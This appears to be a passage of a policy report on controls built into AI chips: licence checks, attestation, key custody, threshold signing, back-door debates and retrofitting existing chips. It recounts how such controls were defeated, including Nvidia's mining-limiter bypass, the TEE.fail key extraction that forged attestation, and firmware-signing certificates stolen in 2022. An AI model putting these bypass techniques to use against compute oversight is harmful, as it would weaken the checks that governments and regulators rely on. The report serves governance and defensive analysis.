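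Three weeks later Nvidia released a test driver that accidentally removed the limit on mining speed. The company withdrew the driver, but owners had already saved copies. It then sold revised versions of several cards, and by August 2021 mining software could recover about 70% of their normal speed. In May 2022 developers announced that they had restored full speed. Ethereum stopped using mining that September, which removed the main reason to bypass the limit.

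Miners did not need to alter any hardware to get past the limiter. It had to recognise one kind of work, so they could change their software until it no longer looked like that work or the limiter no longer responded. Detectors that look for hidden training have the same weakness. A licence check does not, because it stops the chip whatever the chip is computing. But both detectors and licence checks would depend on a company never releasing a signed version that leaves them out.

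### Attacks on trusted execution environments

Trusted execution environments are the closest precedent, since Nvidia's confidential mode relies on one in the CPU. The GPU releases its session keys only after the reports from the CPU and GPU pass their checks, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

In October 2025, researchers from Purdue University and Georgia Tech published TEE.fail, an attack that broke the CPU's half of this arrangement. They placed a small circuit board between a server's memory and its slot, recorded the encrypted traffic, and worked out secret keys from it. SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD* puts the cost of the board at under $1,000, compared with around $170,000 for such equipment in earlier work. With the stolen keys, the researchers ran AI work on a GPU outside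 any protected environment and still passed Nvidia's attestation. Some of the keys came from fully updated machines, according to The Hacker News (2025).

Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) adds that the attacker must also compromise the core of the server's operating system. This hinders an intruder in a cloud company's data centre, but an owner already controls the operating system.

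The researchers took these keys from the CPU and did not extract the GPU's own fused key. A regulator could still use the GPU's key to identify it, but could not trust the CPU's report of the software running alongside the GPU. Unless the verifier has a list of the processors it expects, an attacker could also use a key from one server to attest to work on thousands of others.

TEE.fail followed two similar attacks on servers with older memory. One of them, Battering RAM, used a module that cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, the Belgian university whose researchers built it. The same team had published an attack called BadRAM in 2024. Intel and AMD responded to BadRAM with software fixes, but Battering RAM showed that the hardware was still vulnerable.

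In response to TEE.fail, Intel and AMD said their products' protections do not cover attacks that require physical access, and SC Media reports that neither company plans to issue a fix. Nvidia also excludes such attacks. These exclusions may be acceptable to a cloud customer but not to a regulator, who has to consider attacks by the chip's owner.

Attackers often don't need physical access. Ansari lists flaws in SGX, Intel's older protected environment, and calls its history cautionary. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists software attacks on AMD's protected virtual machines in 2023 and on Intel's in 2024. In 2026 Tom's Hardware described Fabricked, an attack that could let a malicious cloud operator read a customer's protected memory and forge attestation reports from AMD processors without touching the machine.

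*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) demonstrates a software-only attack that extracts the root secret from AMD's EPYC Milan processors, which launched about five years earlier. The attack exploits one flaw to run code on the chip's security processor and another to read the fuses. The processor derives its attestation keys from the root secret and the firmware version, so anyone who has the secret can make a compromised machine appear fully updated. Each processor has its own secret, so an attacker has to repeat the extraction on every machine, but this is much less of a barrier than it was for the Xbox One because the attack doesn't require a laboratory.

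### Which lessons apply to AI chips

Copy protection is harder to enforce than a chip licence because once one person has decrypted a film, anyone can copy it. Nobody can copy the computing power of an unlocked chip, so a smuggler with 10,000 locked chips has to unlock all of them to get their full value.

Attacks are more worthwhile on AI chips because the chips are so expensive. A $600 attack would cost more than an Xbox One owner could save on ten games, but only 2% of the price of an H100. Even if an attack cost $10,000 per chip, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay $100 million to unlock hardware worth $300 million. The Xbox One's design has a twelve-year record against hobbyists, but a chip maker that copied it still would not know how long it would last against a well-funded company.

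Hobbyists can't afford to break AI chips, so fewer people would attack them. This probably delays public attacks, but it also leaves fewer independent researchers to find and report flaws. Anyone can rent time on an H100, but a cloud company won't let a customer take one apart. Gu and colleagues excluded sophisticated physical attacks from their study of the H100, and the TEE.fail researchers worked on the CPU. There is therefore little public evidence about how well an H100's own root of trust would resist an owner with a laboratory.

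Data centres help more with detection than with prevention. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs a large building and roughly 150 megawatts, including servers, networking and cooling. In a country that admits inspectors, such a cluster is much easier to find than modified consoles in people's homes.

Sony and Microsoft could also ban modified consoles from their online services. Similarly, AI chips need firmware updates, drivers and replacement parts, which Nvidia could refuse to supply for a chip that had failed a check. But owners can share drivers and firmware with each other, and unofficial repair shops can provide much of the remaining support. In July 2025 Reuters reported that about a dozen small companies in China specialised in repairing smuggled Nvidia AI chips, and that one of them handled up to 500 a month.

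The protection needs to last only as long as the chip is useful for frontier work, estimated earlier at 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new generation appears. In the table, HDCP and the protections on the PlayStation 3 and Xbox One lasted at least that long, while the mining limiter and the recent protected environments did not. None of these products was designed to resist an attacker with a state's resources. Banks buy strong security modules partly because payment-card companies require them. AI chip makers would need a similar requirement from governments, because their customers are unlikely to ask for chips that resist their own tampering.

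## Who would hold the keys and sign the firmware?

Attestation, licences and rule updates all work because a chip or a verifier trusts anything with a valid signature, so they depend on how well a few organisations protect a few private keys. Someone who steals the right key can get around these controls without opening a chip.

### What a thief could do with each key

| Key | Who holds it | What a thief could do | Chips affected |
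|---|---|---|---|
| The chip's own key | The chip | Pose as that chip, for example in a location check | One |
| Certificate key | Chip maker | Certify invented chips as genuine, so that software could answer for hardware that doesn't exist | None directly, but every attestation check becomes doubtful |
| Firmware-signing key | Chip maker | Sign firmware that skips the licence check or reports false measurements | Every chip that accepts the key |
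| Licence-issuing key | A regulator, in most proposals | Issue unlimited licences | Every chip that accepts the key |

A chip's own key is the least valuable one to steal, but a factory that burns keys into chips could keep copies of them all. Baker and colleagues list secure key generation among the problems that untrusted manufacturing creates. A chip could generate its own key from electronic noise so that the factory never has it, but someone would still have to certify which public key belongs to each chip.

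The firmware-signing key is the most powerful of the keys. In Petrie's firmware design for offline licensing, the public key for checking licences is part of the firmware. Anyone who can sign firmware can therefore substitute their own public key or delete the licence check, even if the regulator's own key is secure. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* avoids this by wiring the public key into the chip's circuits, which updates cannot change. But if the matching private key leaks, nobody can replace the public key on chips already sold. The paper suggests using different keys for different batches. If 100 equal batches had separate keys, a thief with one key could license 1% of the chips.

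An insider could misuse the signing key without stealing it. Petrie notes that an attacker could get an employee of the chip maker to add a back door or produce a modified version of the firmware. Chips would accept the firmware because its signature would be genuine. An insider could also delete every copy of the licence key, and the chips would then stop permanently once their licences ran out. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends encrypted backups in several regions, though each backup gives thieves another place to try to steal the key.

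### The chip maker signs alone

Nvidia alone currently decides which firmware its GPUs will accept, and other companies do the same for some other components on the board, so an AI server already depends on several companies' signing keys. No regulator or customer has to approve a release. When Nvidia accidentally published a driver without its cryptocurrency-mining limit in 2021, nobody outside the company had a chance to stop it.

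Nvidia's product documentation, which Petrie quotes, lists key revocation among the H100's start-up protections, so Nvidia can make chips reject a leaked firmware key. Baker and colleagues think revocation would keep a stolen key from becoming a permanent vulnerability. But a revocation reaches a chip that is cut off from the network only if the chip's owner installs it.

### The theft of Nvidia's certificates in 2022

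In February 2022 an extortion group called Lapsus$ broke into Nvidia's systems and claimed to have copied a terabyte of data. According to Tom's Hardware's *Leaked Nvidia Code-Signing Certificate Now Being Used by Malware*, the stolen data included hardware schematics, firmware, drivers, employee information and two code-signing certificates. The certificates came with the private keys needed to sign software in Nvidia's name. The group demanded, among other things, that Nvidia remove the mining limit from its RTX 30 cards, as Windows Central's *Leaked NVIDIA data is being used to bypass Windows security* reported. The group attacked Nvidia partly because of a restriction the company had built into its chips, and a company that enforced export licences would be a more tempting target.

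The two leaked Nvidia certificates had expired in 2014 and 2018, but Windows still accepted them. ITPro's *Leaked Nvidia certificates used to sign malware bypassing Windows detection* (2022) explains that Windows requires proof of the signing date only for certificates issued after 29 July 2015. Within days of the leak, criminals had used the certificates to sign password-stealing tools and programs for controlling other people's computers.

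The stolen Nvidia certificates were awkward to revoke. According to ThreatDown's *Stolen Nvidia certificates used to sign malware*, Microsoft tolerates expired certificates on drivers so that computers don't break when a certificate runs out. To block the stolen ones, it had to add them to a list of revoked certificates and get that list to every computer. ThreatDown thought Microsoft might hesitate because this could also block genuine Nvidia drivers. Sophos' *Signed driver malware moves up the software trust chain* (2022) found that attackers linked to the Cuba ransomware were still using a driver signed with a leaked Nvidia certificate on 20 September, seven months after the theft, although the certificate was no longer valid. A computer that had not received the revocation would still have trusted the certificate.

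The same attackers also got malicious drivers signed without using stolen keys. Sophos traced eleven related drivers, seven of which were signed through Microsoft's own hardware-compatibility programme. The attackers had somehow got those seven through Microsoft's approval process, so a signer has to check what it signs as well as protect its keys.

These certificates were for Windows software, and the known misuse was against Windows computers, not the start-up checks inside a GPU. Revocation would be harder for AI chips in one respect. Computer owners wanted Windows to reject the malware, and revocation still took a long time to work. A smuggler would want to keep firmware signed with a stolen key, and the firmware could ignore both licences and updates. Revocation would protect only the chips that had not yet loaded that firmware.

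### Who could hold the keys instead

Petrie argues that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have conflicts of interest, such as wanting to avoid bad publicity for refusing one. In Petrie's arrangement, a regulator signs the licences, and the maker could distribute them from its existing servers. The maker would still hold the firmware key, so it could remove the licence check.

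A national agency could take over the firmware key as well, but foreign customers and rival governments would have to trust that agency not to abuse it. The agency would also need the staff to review every update, including urgent security fixes.

An international body would be easier for rivals to accept. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes firmware that would run training only on models that an international authority had approved. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes an agreement among chip-producing states and lists control by several parties as one of the features they could require in advanced chips. An international body that held one key in one building would be as exposed to theft and coercion as Nvidia, but sharing the power to sign among several parties removes that weakness.

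### Three signatures out of five

Suppose the signers in the three-of-five scheme described earlier are the United States, China, the European Union, Japan and India, each with its own private key. A thief with two of the keys cannot sign an update, and if two parties lose their keys, the other three can still issue updates.

Another method, threshold signing in the strict sense, splits a single private key so that the parties jointly produce one ordinary signature. In the toy example introduced earlier, the private key is 7, and the signature on a message whose hash is 4 is 16. Suppose the 7 is split into 3 and 4, and each of two parties holds one part. The first party raises 4 to the 3rd power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. The second does the same with the 4th power and gets 25. Multiplying 31 by 25 gives 775, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 33. This is the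 same signature, and neither party needed the whole key. Real three-of-five schemes divide the key in a more elaborate way, so that any three parts are enough.

This method would suit chips that can check only one signature, because the chips could not tell that several parties had produced it. For chips already on sale, though, Nvidia has had the complete key from the start and could not easily prove that it had destroyed every copy.

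Requiring more signatures makes abuse harder and deadlock more likely. The table assumes, for illustration, that each of the five parties has a 5% chance of having its key stolen and a 10% chance of refusing to sign a given update, independently of the others.

| Signatures needed | Chance that thieves have enough keys | Chance that too few parties sign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
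| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

Requiring three of five signatures looks like a good compromise here, but real parties are not independent. Allies tend to vote together, and if all five kept their keys in the same model of security device, one flaw could expose every key.

A majority of approvers can also target one country, for example with a rule that slows a type of chip used mainly there (Aarne and Petrie, 2025, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*). Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on a veto for this reason, so their basic design requires every approver to sign a rule change. The rules can then be no stricter than the most risk-tolerant approver will accept.

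In their design each update also expires, perhaps after three months, so that owners can't stay on old rules. If the approvers failed to agree on the next one, every chip would lock. A government that had secretly removed the controls from its own chips could shut down everyone else's by refusing to sign.

To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie would let a smaller group of parties extend the life of the current version. But a government could then publicly sign a stricter update while secretly extending the old version for its own data centres, whose chips could not detect that a newer one existed. One remedy is to keep each approver's key inside a guarantee processor that numbers its signatures and will not sign two conflicting versions. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

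Licences raise the same trade-off, and the proposals resolve it differently. Petrie suggests requiring perhaps two-thirds of the approved regulators to sign each licence, which protects against key theft. Aarne and Petrie suggest that a licence from any one of the major states could be enough, so chips would stop only if all of those states agreed to stop them. That protects owners from a hostile government, but a thief would need only one key.

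### Controlling what gets signed

A hardware security module can sign with a key without revealing it, which makes the key hard to copy. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* recommends such modules for licence keys, along with strict control of who can enter the rooms that house them. The modules don't help if an authorised employee submits the wrong file for signing.

Rollback protection stops owners from reinstalling old firmware. The chip permanently stores the lowest firmware version it may run, and that number can only rise. If version 12 has a flaw that lets owners skip the licence check, the maker releases version 13 and raises the minimum to 13. Petrie points out that a chip last updated before then can keep running version 12 indefinitely, so a regulator should ask for an attestation report that includes the stored minimum. Rollback protection also gives states a reason to delay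 installing a new rule, because a state that waits until its rivals have installed it becomes the only one able to break it.

A regulator also needs to know that the approved firmware kept running between checks. Baker and colleagues suggest a hardware counter that records any firmware swap, or attestation requests at random times that leave too little time to switch back to the approved version.

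Open source code lets outsiders look for back doors in an update, but chips run the compiled file. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the published code gets the same file, bit for bit. An outsider can then compile the code and check that the file's hash matches the one the approvers signed. Compilers often insert dates or file locations that change the hash, so developers have to remove these differences.

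Even then, an approver might secretly sign a second version for a few chips. Petrie and Aarne note that a signature proves that an update was signed, but proving that a party did not sign something would probably require evidence from every device that holds that party's key. A public log could address this problem. The log's operator adds the hash of each release to a list that can only grow, and chips load only firmware that comes with proof that it is on the list. Web browsers use similar logs to expose wrongly issued website certificates. A secret release would then either fail to load or become visible to everyone. The operator could still show one list to the public and another to an isolated chip, so several parties would need to keep copies and sign the same list.

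### Checking that the factory built the published design

All of these safeguards depend on the chip enforcing them. To compare a finished chip with its published design, a laboratory would grind the chip away layer by layer and photograph the circuits with an electron microscope. This destroys the chip, so inspectors can examine only a sample of chips.

Aarne and Petrie suggest extensive tests on one finished device in 1,000, with the most expensive imaging on only some of those. If a factory slipped in 1,000 altered devices, the sample would have a 63% chance of including at least one. With 100, the chance falls to about 10%. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one of 100, inspectors would have to test about 3% of production. Testing that many would be very expensive for complete AI chips but more reasonable for a small, separate guarantee processor, which would also have far fewer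 circuits to compare.

Aarne and Petrie would add other safeguards during production:

- The factory's equipment would need authorisation before it could make any other design.
- A different organisation from the manufacturer would test every guarantee processor.
- Customers would receive devices at random, so that a cheater could not buy up an altered batch.
- Security researchers could obtain randomly chosen devices to attack.

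Nobody has yet run such a system for AI chips. It would require governments to let each other's inspectors into some of the world's most secretive factories.

Imaging can also miss some changes to a chip. In 2013 researchers showed that changing the chemical treatment of a few transistors could weaken a chip's random numbers without altering its wiring. Another team later found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes, but inspectors would have to know to look for them.

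Designers can rely less on imaging. Petrie and Aarne suggest running the rules on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user configures after manufacture. Its regular structure is easier to inspect, and the manufacturer can't know in advance where a particular check will be placed. Aarne and Petrie also describe a device with two processors, one from each rival bloc, that locks if their outputs differ. They accept that this might double the security overhead, for example from 5% to 10% of the cost, and that both sides would still have to trust the enclosure around the part that compares the outputs.

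Inspecting a sample of chips also reveals little about data that differs from chip to chip. In Aarne and Petrie's design, the approvers' public keys go into each guarantee processor during assembly, after the factory has made the circuits. Someone on the assembly line could add another approver's key to a few devices without changing the silicon. Wiring the public keys into the circuits, as in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, would make such a change visible under the microscope, but the list of approvers could never be changed afterward.

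## Are these features back doors, and how could governments abuse them?

The rightful holder of a signing key has some power over other people's machines, even if nobody steals the key. Critics call that power a back door or a kill switch, often without distinguishing between the two.

### Three words for outside control

BusinessLIVE's *Nvidia urges US against location verification, reiterates its chips have no backdoors* (2025) defines a back door as a hidden way around a system's normal security checks. A kill switch lets someone other than the owner turn a device off. A disclosed control is a restriction or reporting function that the seller documents for buyers before they pay. A kill switch that buyers know about is therefore not a back door, and a back door may not allow anyone to turn the device off.

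| Mechanism | What an outsider can do with it | Description that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation and location checks | Learn the chip's identity, software and rough location, if the owner lets it answer | Disclosed control that cannot disable the chip |
| Metering log | Learn how much the chip has computed | Disclosed control that cannot disable the chip |
| Fixed set of partner chips | Nothing after the sale, unless a regulator can change the limit | Disclosed control |
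| Offline licensing | Stop the chip by not renewing its licence | Disclosed kill switch with a delay |
| Guarantee processor with compulsory updates | Block some or all computation under new rules | Disclosed kill switch |
| Secret function in the firmware | Whatever the function allows | Back door |

Nobody sends an "off" command to a licensed chip, but an authority that stops renewing licences gets the same result days or weeks later.

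A chip with disclosed controls can still contain a back door. Nvidia's GPU firmware is closed, so outsiders cannot search it for secret functions and have no good way to check whether an accusation or a denial of a back door is true.

### Nvidia and the Chinese regulator

Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025) reported on 5 May that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who once designed chips for physics experiments, was planning a bill to track exported AI chips and stop unlicensed ones from starting up. The second measure would be a kill switch. Four days later Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act, which covered location checks but not the start-up lock. In July the White House also recommended exploring location checks.

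Meanwhile, Nvidia was trying to sell the H20, a chip it had made for China. The US government had blocked sales in April, and in July Nvidia said they would resume. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned the company. In a statement quoted in TRT World's *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor security risks' in H20 chips* (2025), the regulator mentioned the American calls for tracking and claimed that US experts had revealed "mature" tracking and remote-shutdown technologies in Nvidia's chips. It cited three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, and told Nvidia to explain the risks and hand over supporting documents.

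The claim about tracking had some basis. Foster had told Reuters that much of the necessary technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts agreed. But a start-up lock would be technically harder than location checks, according to the same Reuters report. The regulator gave no evidence in its quoted statement that the H20 had one.

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson said in a statement carried by Fortune (2025) that the company's chips had no back doors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them". On 5 August Nvidia published a longer reply in English and Chinese, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which was aimed as much at Washington as at Beijing. Nvidia argued that GPUs should never have kill switches, because a built-in control is a single point of failure that hackers could exploit. It compared a kill switch to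 a car dealer keeping a remote control for the customer's parking brake.

The post also argued that optional software features under the user's control, such as a phone's location finder, were not back doors, whereas a control wired into the chip was a permanent flaw. Nvidia had itself sold gaming cards with a limit on cryptocurrency mining that many owners did not want, although it had announced the limit.

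Today Headline's *China fears Nvidia chips could track, trace and shut down its AIs* quotes a Chinese commentator who urged companies to stop using the H20 if it had any security loophole and predicted that users of Chinese chips would win in the end. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told large Chinese technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China. According to a summary of Nvidia's November results by the software company VectorShift, the expected H20 orders never came.

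In December 2025 President Trump allowed sales of the more powerful H200 in return for 25% of the proceeds. By November 2026 Nvidia was selling only small numbers in China, partly because the Chinese government was slow to approve purchases, according to The Business Times' *Empty offices, ties to blacklisted firms* (2026). The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that US officials had by then cleared the sale of about 880,000 less advanced American chips to Chinese buyers.

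It is hard to say how much of this reluctance came from fear of back doors, because Beijing also wants its own chip industry to grow and the American conditions made shipments difficult, as The Korea Times' *How China gets the Nvidia chips it needs to develop AI* (2026) notes. An analyst it quotes says Chinese companies still train their models on the most advanced Nvidia chips. Some rent them in other countries, where they have less control over the hardware than an owner would. In June, The Next Web (2026) put the grey-market price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips in China at about $1 million, nearly double the US list price. The B300 belongs to the Blackwell generation, for which Nvidia had first planned its location checks. Buyers who pay that much either don't believe the chips have a back door or don't think it matters enough to stop them from buying.

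### Buyers in Europe, the Gulf and Asia

European officials talk about kill switches more than about back doors. After the Trump administration sanctioned the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, Microsoft cancelled his email account. Associated Press' *European Union launches tech sovereignty initiative to boost chips, cloud and AI* (2026) says this raised fears of a kill switch in American services. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, wants the most sensitive public services to rule out a kill switch. *Τεχνολογική κυριαρχία*, from the Cypriot outlet Philenews, reports that she named hospitals, defence and the courts.

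Companies have noticed the demand. *Europe's cloud sovereignty push gains ground, but US hyperscalers remain dominant* quotes Markus Noga of IONOS, Germany's largest hosting company, as saying the real value lies in "not being subject to a kill switch". Deutsche Telekom's T-Systems said demand for its European-controlled cloud had more than quadrupled since mid-2025.

These statements concern cloud services and email, not chips. But owning chips is currently safer for customers with such fears, because a GPU in a German data centre keeps working even if the US and German governments quarrel. That advantage would disappear if the GPU needed a renewable licence from the US government to run.

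In June 2026 the US government ordered the American developer Anthropic to shut down its two most powerful models, citing a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic called the order disproportionate. The order applied to models and did not require any feature in a chip. Adshead (2026) wrote in *Data dive* in early July that the United States had shown it could wield an AI "kill switch" while the EU and the UK were bringing in measures to reduce their dependence.

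Gulf buyers have so far accepted oversight in return for chips. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, on condition that they met strict security and reporting requirements.

Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said in November 2026 that Singapore does not enforce American export controls but does not want companies to use the country to evade them. He added that the chips bought by the Singaporean company Megaspeed never entered Singapore. A location check run by the chip maker might suit a government in that position, since it would not have to enforce another country's law itself.

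### The Clipper chip

Nvidia's post cites the Clipper chip as a warning. The US National Security Agency designed the chip to encrypt telephone calls, and the government announced it in 1993. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each kept half of a copy. When a call began, the chip encrypted the key for that call with its own key and sent the result in a short block of data. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could collect both halves, rebuild the chip's key and listen.

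To stop users from sending a meaningless block instead, the block included a 16-bit checksum, a short number computed from the rest of its contents. The receiving phone refused to decrypt a call if the checksum was wrong.

In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, showed that this protection was too weak. A 16-bit number has only 65,536 possible values, so a user could feed random blocks to a Clipper device until one passed. At the speed Blaze measured, this took about 40 minutes on average. The call would then be fully encrypted, but the block would contain nothing useful to the police. Clipper's best-known flaw therefore let owners escape the government's control, rather than helping hackers listen in, and a licence check faces the same danger.

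The government gave up on Clipper within about three years. Privacy groups and technology companies objected to the stored keys, the encryption method was secret, and people could get strong encryption software for free. Foreign customers had little reason to buy a phone whose keys the U.S. government held.

*The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill by the American advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, gives three reasons why location checks are different. They could arrive as a software update, they would not expose anyone's data, and companies would run them openly, rather than the government running them in a classified programme. This is a good answer for location checks but a weaker one for embedded licences, which need new circuits and a central key, though they would not let anyone read the owner's data either.

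Clipper is also relevant to the idea of sharing a key among several signers. The government split every Clipper key between two agencies, but this reassured few people because both were in the executive branch. A scheme with five signers would have the same problem if all five answered to one government.

### Hackers and surveillance

Nvidia's main technical objection is that any deliberate control gives attackers something new to exploit. CAIS Action Fund replies that location checks would use the attestation features Nvidia already sells. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* points out that timing a chip's replies requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. The extra risk from such a check looks small, although the servers that collect the replies would be a new target.

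Licensing adds more risk, because an attacker could stop a country's chips by disabling the licence servers for long enough, without finding any flaw in the chips.

Dalrymple is more hopeful than most about preventing flaws. In his 2025 talk he said that HACMS, a US defence research project, had shown between 2013 and 2017 that engineers can write software with no exploitable bugs by proving mathematically that it does what its specification requires. He thinks AI could make such proofs much cheaper. But he said that Nvidia's drivers still needed such a proof, and that it was less clear whether anyone could secure the hardware against physical and electromagnetic attacks. A proof also doesn't protect a chip's owner from a power that the specification itself includes.

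Some people also worry that location checks would turn into general surveillance of computing. CAIS Action Fund replies that a check would show only that a chip was within about 50 miles of a place, and that the chip maker would keep this information to itself unless it found credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. It adds that operators already record far more about their chips, including power use and temperature. But operators collect those records themselves, whereas location checks would have a supplier monitor their chips on behalf of a foreign government.

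Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, collects more than the location check that CAIS Action Fund describes. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that an open-source, read-only program on the customer's servers sends the chips' telemetry to a cloud service run by Nvidia. With readings like those that Rahman and Tajdari used, Nvidia could still tell when a customer was training a model. The information will not stay with the company, because Nvidia wants the tool to confirm chips' identity and location in audits by the US export-control bureau, as IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports.

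### Pressure on allies and critics

The United States can already put pressure on an ally by refusing to sell it more chips, but the chips the ally already has keep working. Licences would extend the pressure to those chips. If renewals stopped, a ministry that used seven-day licences and held one spare licence would have at most two weeks to give in, find other hardware or shut down its services.

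Dalrymple's requirement that authorities publish their rules would protect an ally against a secret shutdown. He also suggests that a government could receive a model that it can run on its own hardware but cannot retrain, and that the supplier cannot later withdraw. These ideas offer less protection against an open threat to stop the chips, which is what European officials seem to fear, unless any one of several rival governments can sign the licence alone. That arrangement makes smuggling easier for anyone with a friendly government.

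A government could also use licences against a critic at home. Because each licence names a particular chip, an official could renew every licence except those held by a newspaper or an opposition party's research group, and blame missing paperwork. Publishing every licence would not fully prevent this, since a refusal leaves no licence to publish. The authority could promise automatic renewal to every owner who meets fixed conditions, with a right of appeal. But if licences last seven days, the appeal would have to succeed within days to prevent a shutdown, or the chips would have to keep running until a court decides.

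Limits that nobody can change after the sale avoid most of these abuses. A fixed set of 128 chips works the same way for a ministry, a newspaper and a smuggler, and no official can tighten the limit later. But regulators want flexible rules because fixed limits go out of date.

### Rules that widen after installation

Nvidia's location tool is an example of a voluntary feature becoming compulsory. In December 2025 the company described it as an optional update that customers could install themselves. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol if they wanted official partner status, which brings preferred access to Nvidia's chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside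 the United States to use the tool.

The tool covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia had not said how it would punish a company that refused. The software still cannot switch off a chip, but for these companies it is no longer an optional feature under the user's control. Nvidia had relied on that distinction in 2025.

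CAIS Action Fund says the Chip Security Act "explicitly forbids" back doors and kill switches. But the clause it quotes only bars anyone from reading the Act as *requiring* mechanisms that hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism" (geofencing restricts a device to certain places). Officials could not use the Act to demand a kill switch, but the clause would not stop a chip maker from adding one or Congress from requiring one in a later law. Foster had already said he wanted chips that would not start without a licence.

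Programmable chips raise the same worry on a larger scale. Dalrymple suggests that a guarantee processor could enforce a worldwide cap on advanced AI agents, using 50,000 tradable permits similar to taxi medallions. An owner who accepted the processor as a way to limit training runs might reasonably object to that. As a remedy, Dalrymple proposes letting rule updates permanently narrow what later updates can do, so that the authorities could, for example, give up the power to restrict ordinary inference. This would be a much stronger promise than a clause in a law, but it needs the unchangeable layer of firmware that early devices would probably lack. For now, a foreign buyer's protection against wider rules is mostly the exporting country's law, which that country can amend.

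## Can existing chips be upgraded, and which chips would escape?

Millions of AI chips already sold have no licence check or guarantee processor. By Epoch AI's estimates, Nvidia alone sold about 9.5 million data-centre AI chips between the start of 2022 and October 2025. Engineers could add functions to some existing chips through software, firmware or extra hardware. But the quickest methods depend heavily on the owner's cooperation, and the methods most likely to withstand a hostile owner work only on chips not yet made.

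### From a software update to new silicon

The table lists four ways to add a mechanism, starting with the quickest. Most of the times and costs are estimates by Petrie and Aarne, and the firmware times come from Petrie's proposal for offline licensing. The last column uses Ansari's three classes of opponent: firms, non-state groups and states.

| Method | Time needed | Main cost | What it can do | Opponents it suits |
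|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software agent on the server | Simple versions exist now | Programming and a few servers | Report on the chip, but not stop it | Firms that mostly cooperate |
| Signed firmware | Three months for a proof of concept; up to a year for chips in use | The chip maker's engineers | Report on the chip, slow it or stop it | Firms that attack only through software |
| Added board or casing | One to three years for seals; two to four for a guarantee processor | $10–100 million to develop, plus parts and fitting | Record work, and block it if the device sits on a route the chip needs | Non-state groups; states only if inspectors visit |
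| New silicon | One to four years to reach all leading designs, then several more to spread | Design work and a little chip area | All of the above, from inside the chip | The widest range, though a state might still alter some chips |

Nvidia's location tool is a software agent that the company first planned for its Blackwell chips. In December 2025 TRT World reported that Nvidia was also looking for ways to support the older Hopper and Ampere generations. The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were developing agents that record how a developer trained a model. In EQTY Lab's approach, as Petrie and Aarne describe it, keys in the CPU and GPU sign a list of the software that the machine loads first. A temporary key then signs any code or data the machine loads later, and an auditor can check the developer's full logs against these signatures.

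Any company can write such an agent, and it needs no new parts. But the owner can run the chip without it, so the record doesn't cover work done while the agent was off. An owner who extracted a CPU's secret keys, as the TEE.fail researchers did, could also forge the record. Petrie and Aarne think software may still be good enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat the checks.

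Firmware can stop a chip as well as report on it. Each Nvidia GPU reportedly has 10 to 40 small control processors that could run the new firmware. A regulator would need help from the company that signs the firmware, either Nvidia or another company that makes parts for the board.

Petrie and Aarne suggest combining the two methods. A regulator would renew a chip's licence only after receiving signed records from the software showing that the chip's recent work had followed the rules, so the owner would have a reason to send them. Someone could still get modified firmware past the signature check with a well-timed voltage disturbance, though designers can make this harder by repeating the check.

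Owners of chips already sold would also have to install the update, and someone who bought an H100 in 2023 has no reason to install firmware that makes the chip stop working without a licence. Nvidia could make the update a condition of something the owner wants, such as repairs, new drivers or the next order. Established cloud companies would probably agree, but a smuggler who already relies on unofficial repair shops could refuse, so the update would restrict honest owners first.

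Adding hardware depends less on the chip maker. An outside company could build a device that measures a chip's power draw, or one that plugs into a spare slot and reads the chip's memory. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 rack has eight slots for storage drives, and operators may not use all of them. An operator could also replace the network card or the server management module, two of the locations considered earlier for a guarantee processor.

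Petrie and Aarne guess that buyers might accept an extra cost of up to 20% with support from the highest levels, compared with the 1–2% they expect in ordinary circumstances. On a $30,000 chip, that is up to $6,000 rather than $300–600. An owner can remove an added device more easily than part of the silicon, so it would need seals or a casing around it and the chip. Such devices matter most if governments reach an agreement suddenly, because governments could add them to chips already in use, including those in countries that can't buy Nvidia's latest models.

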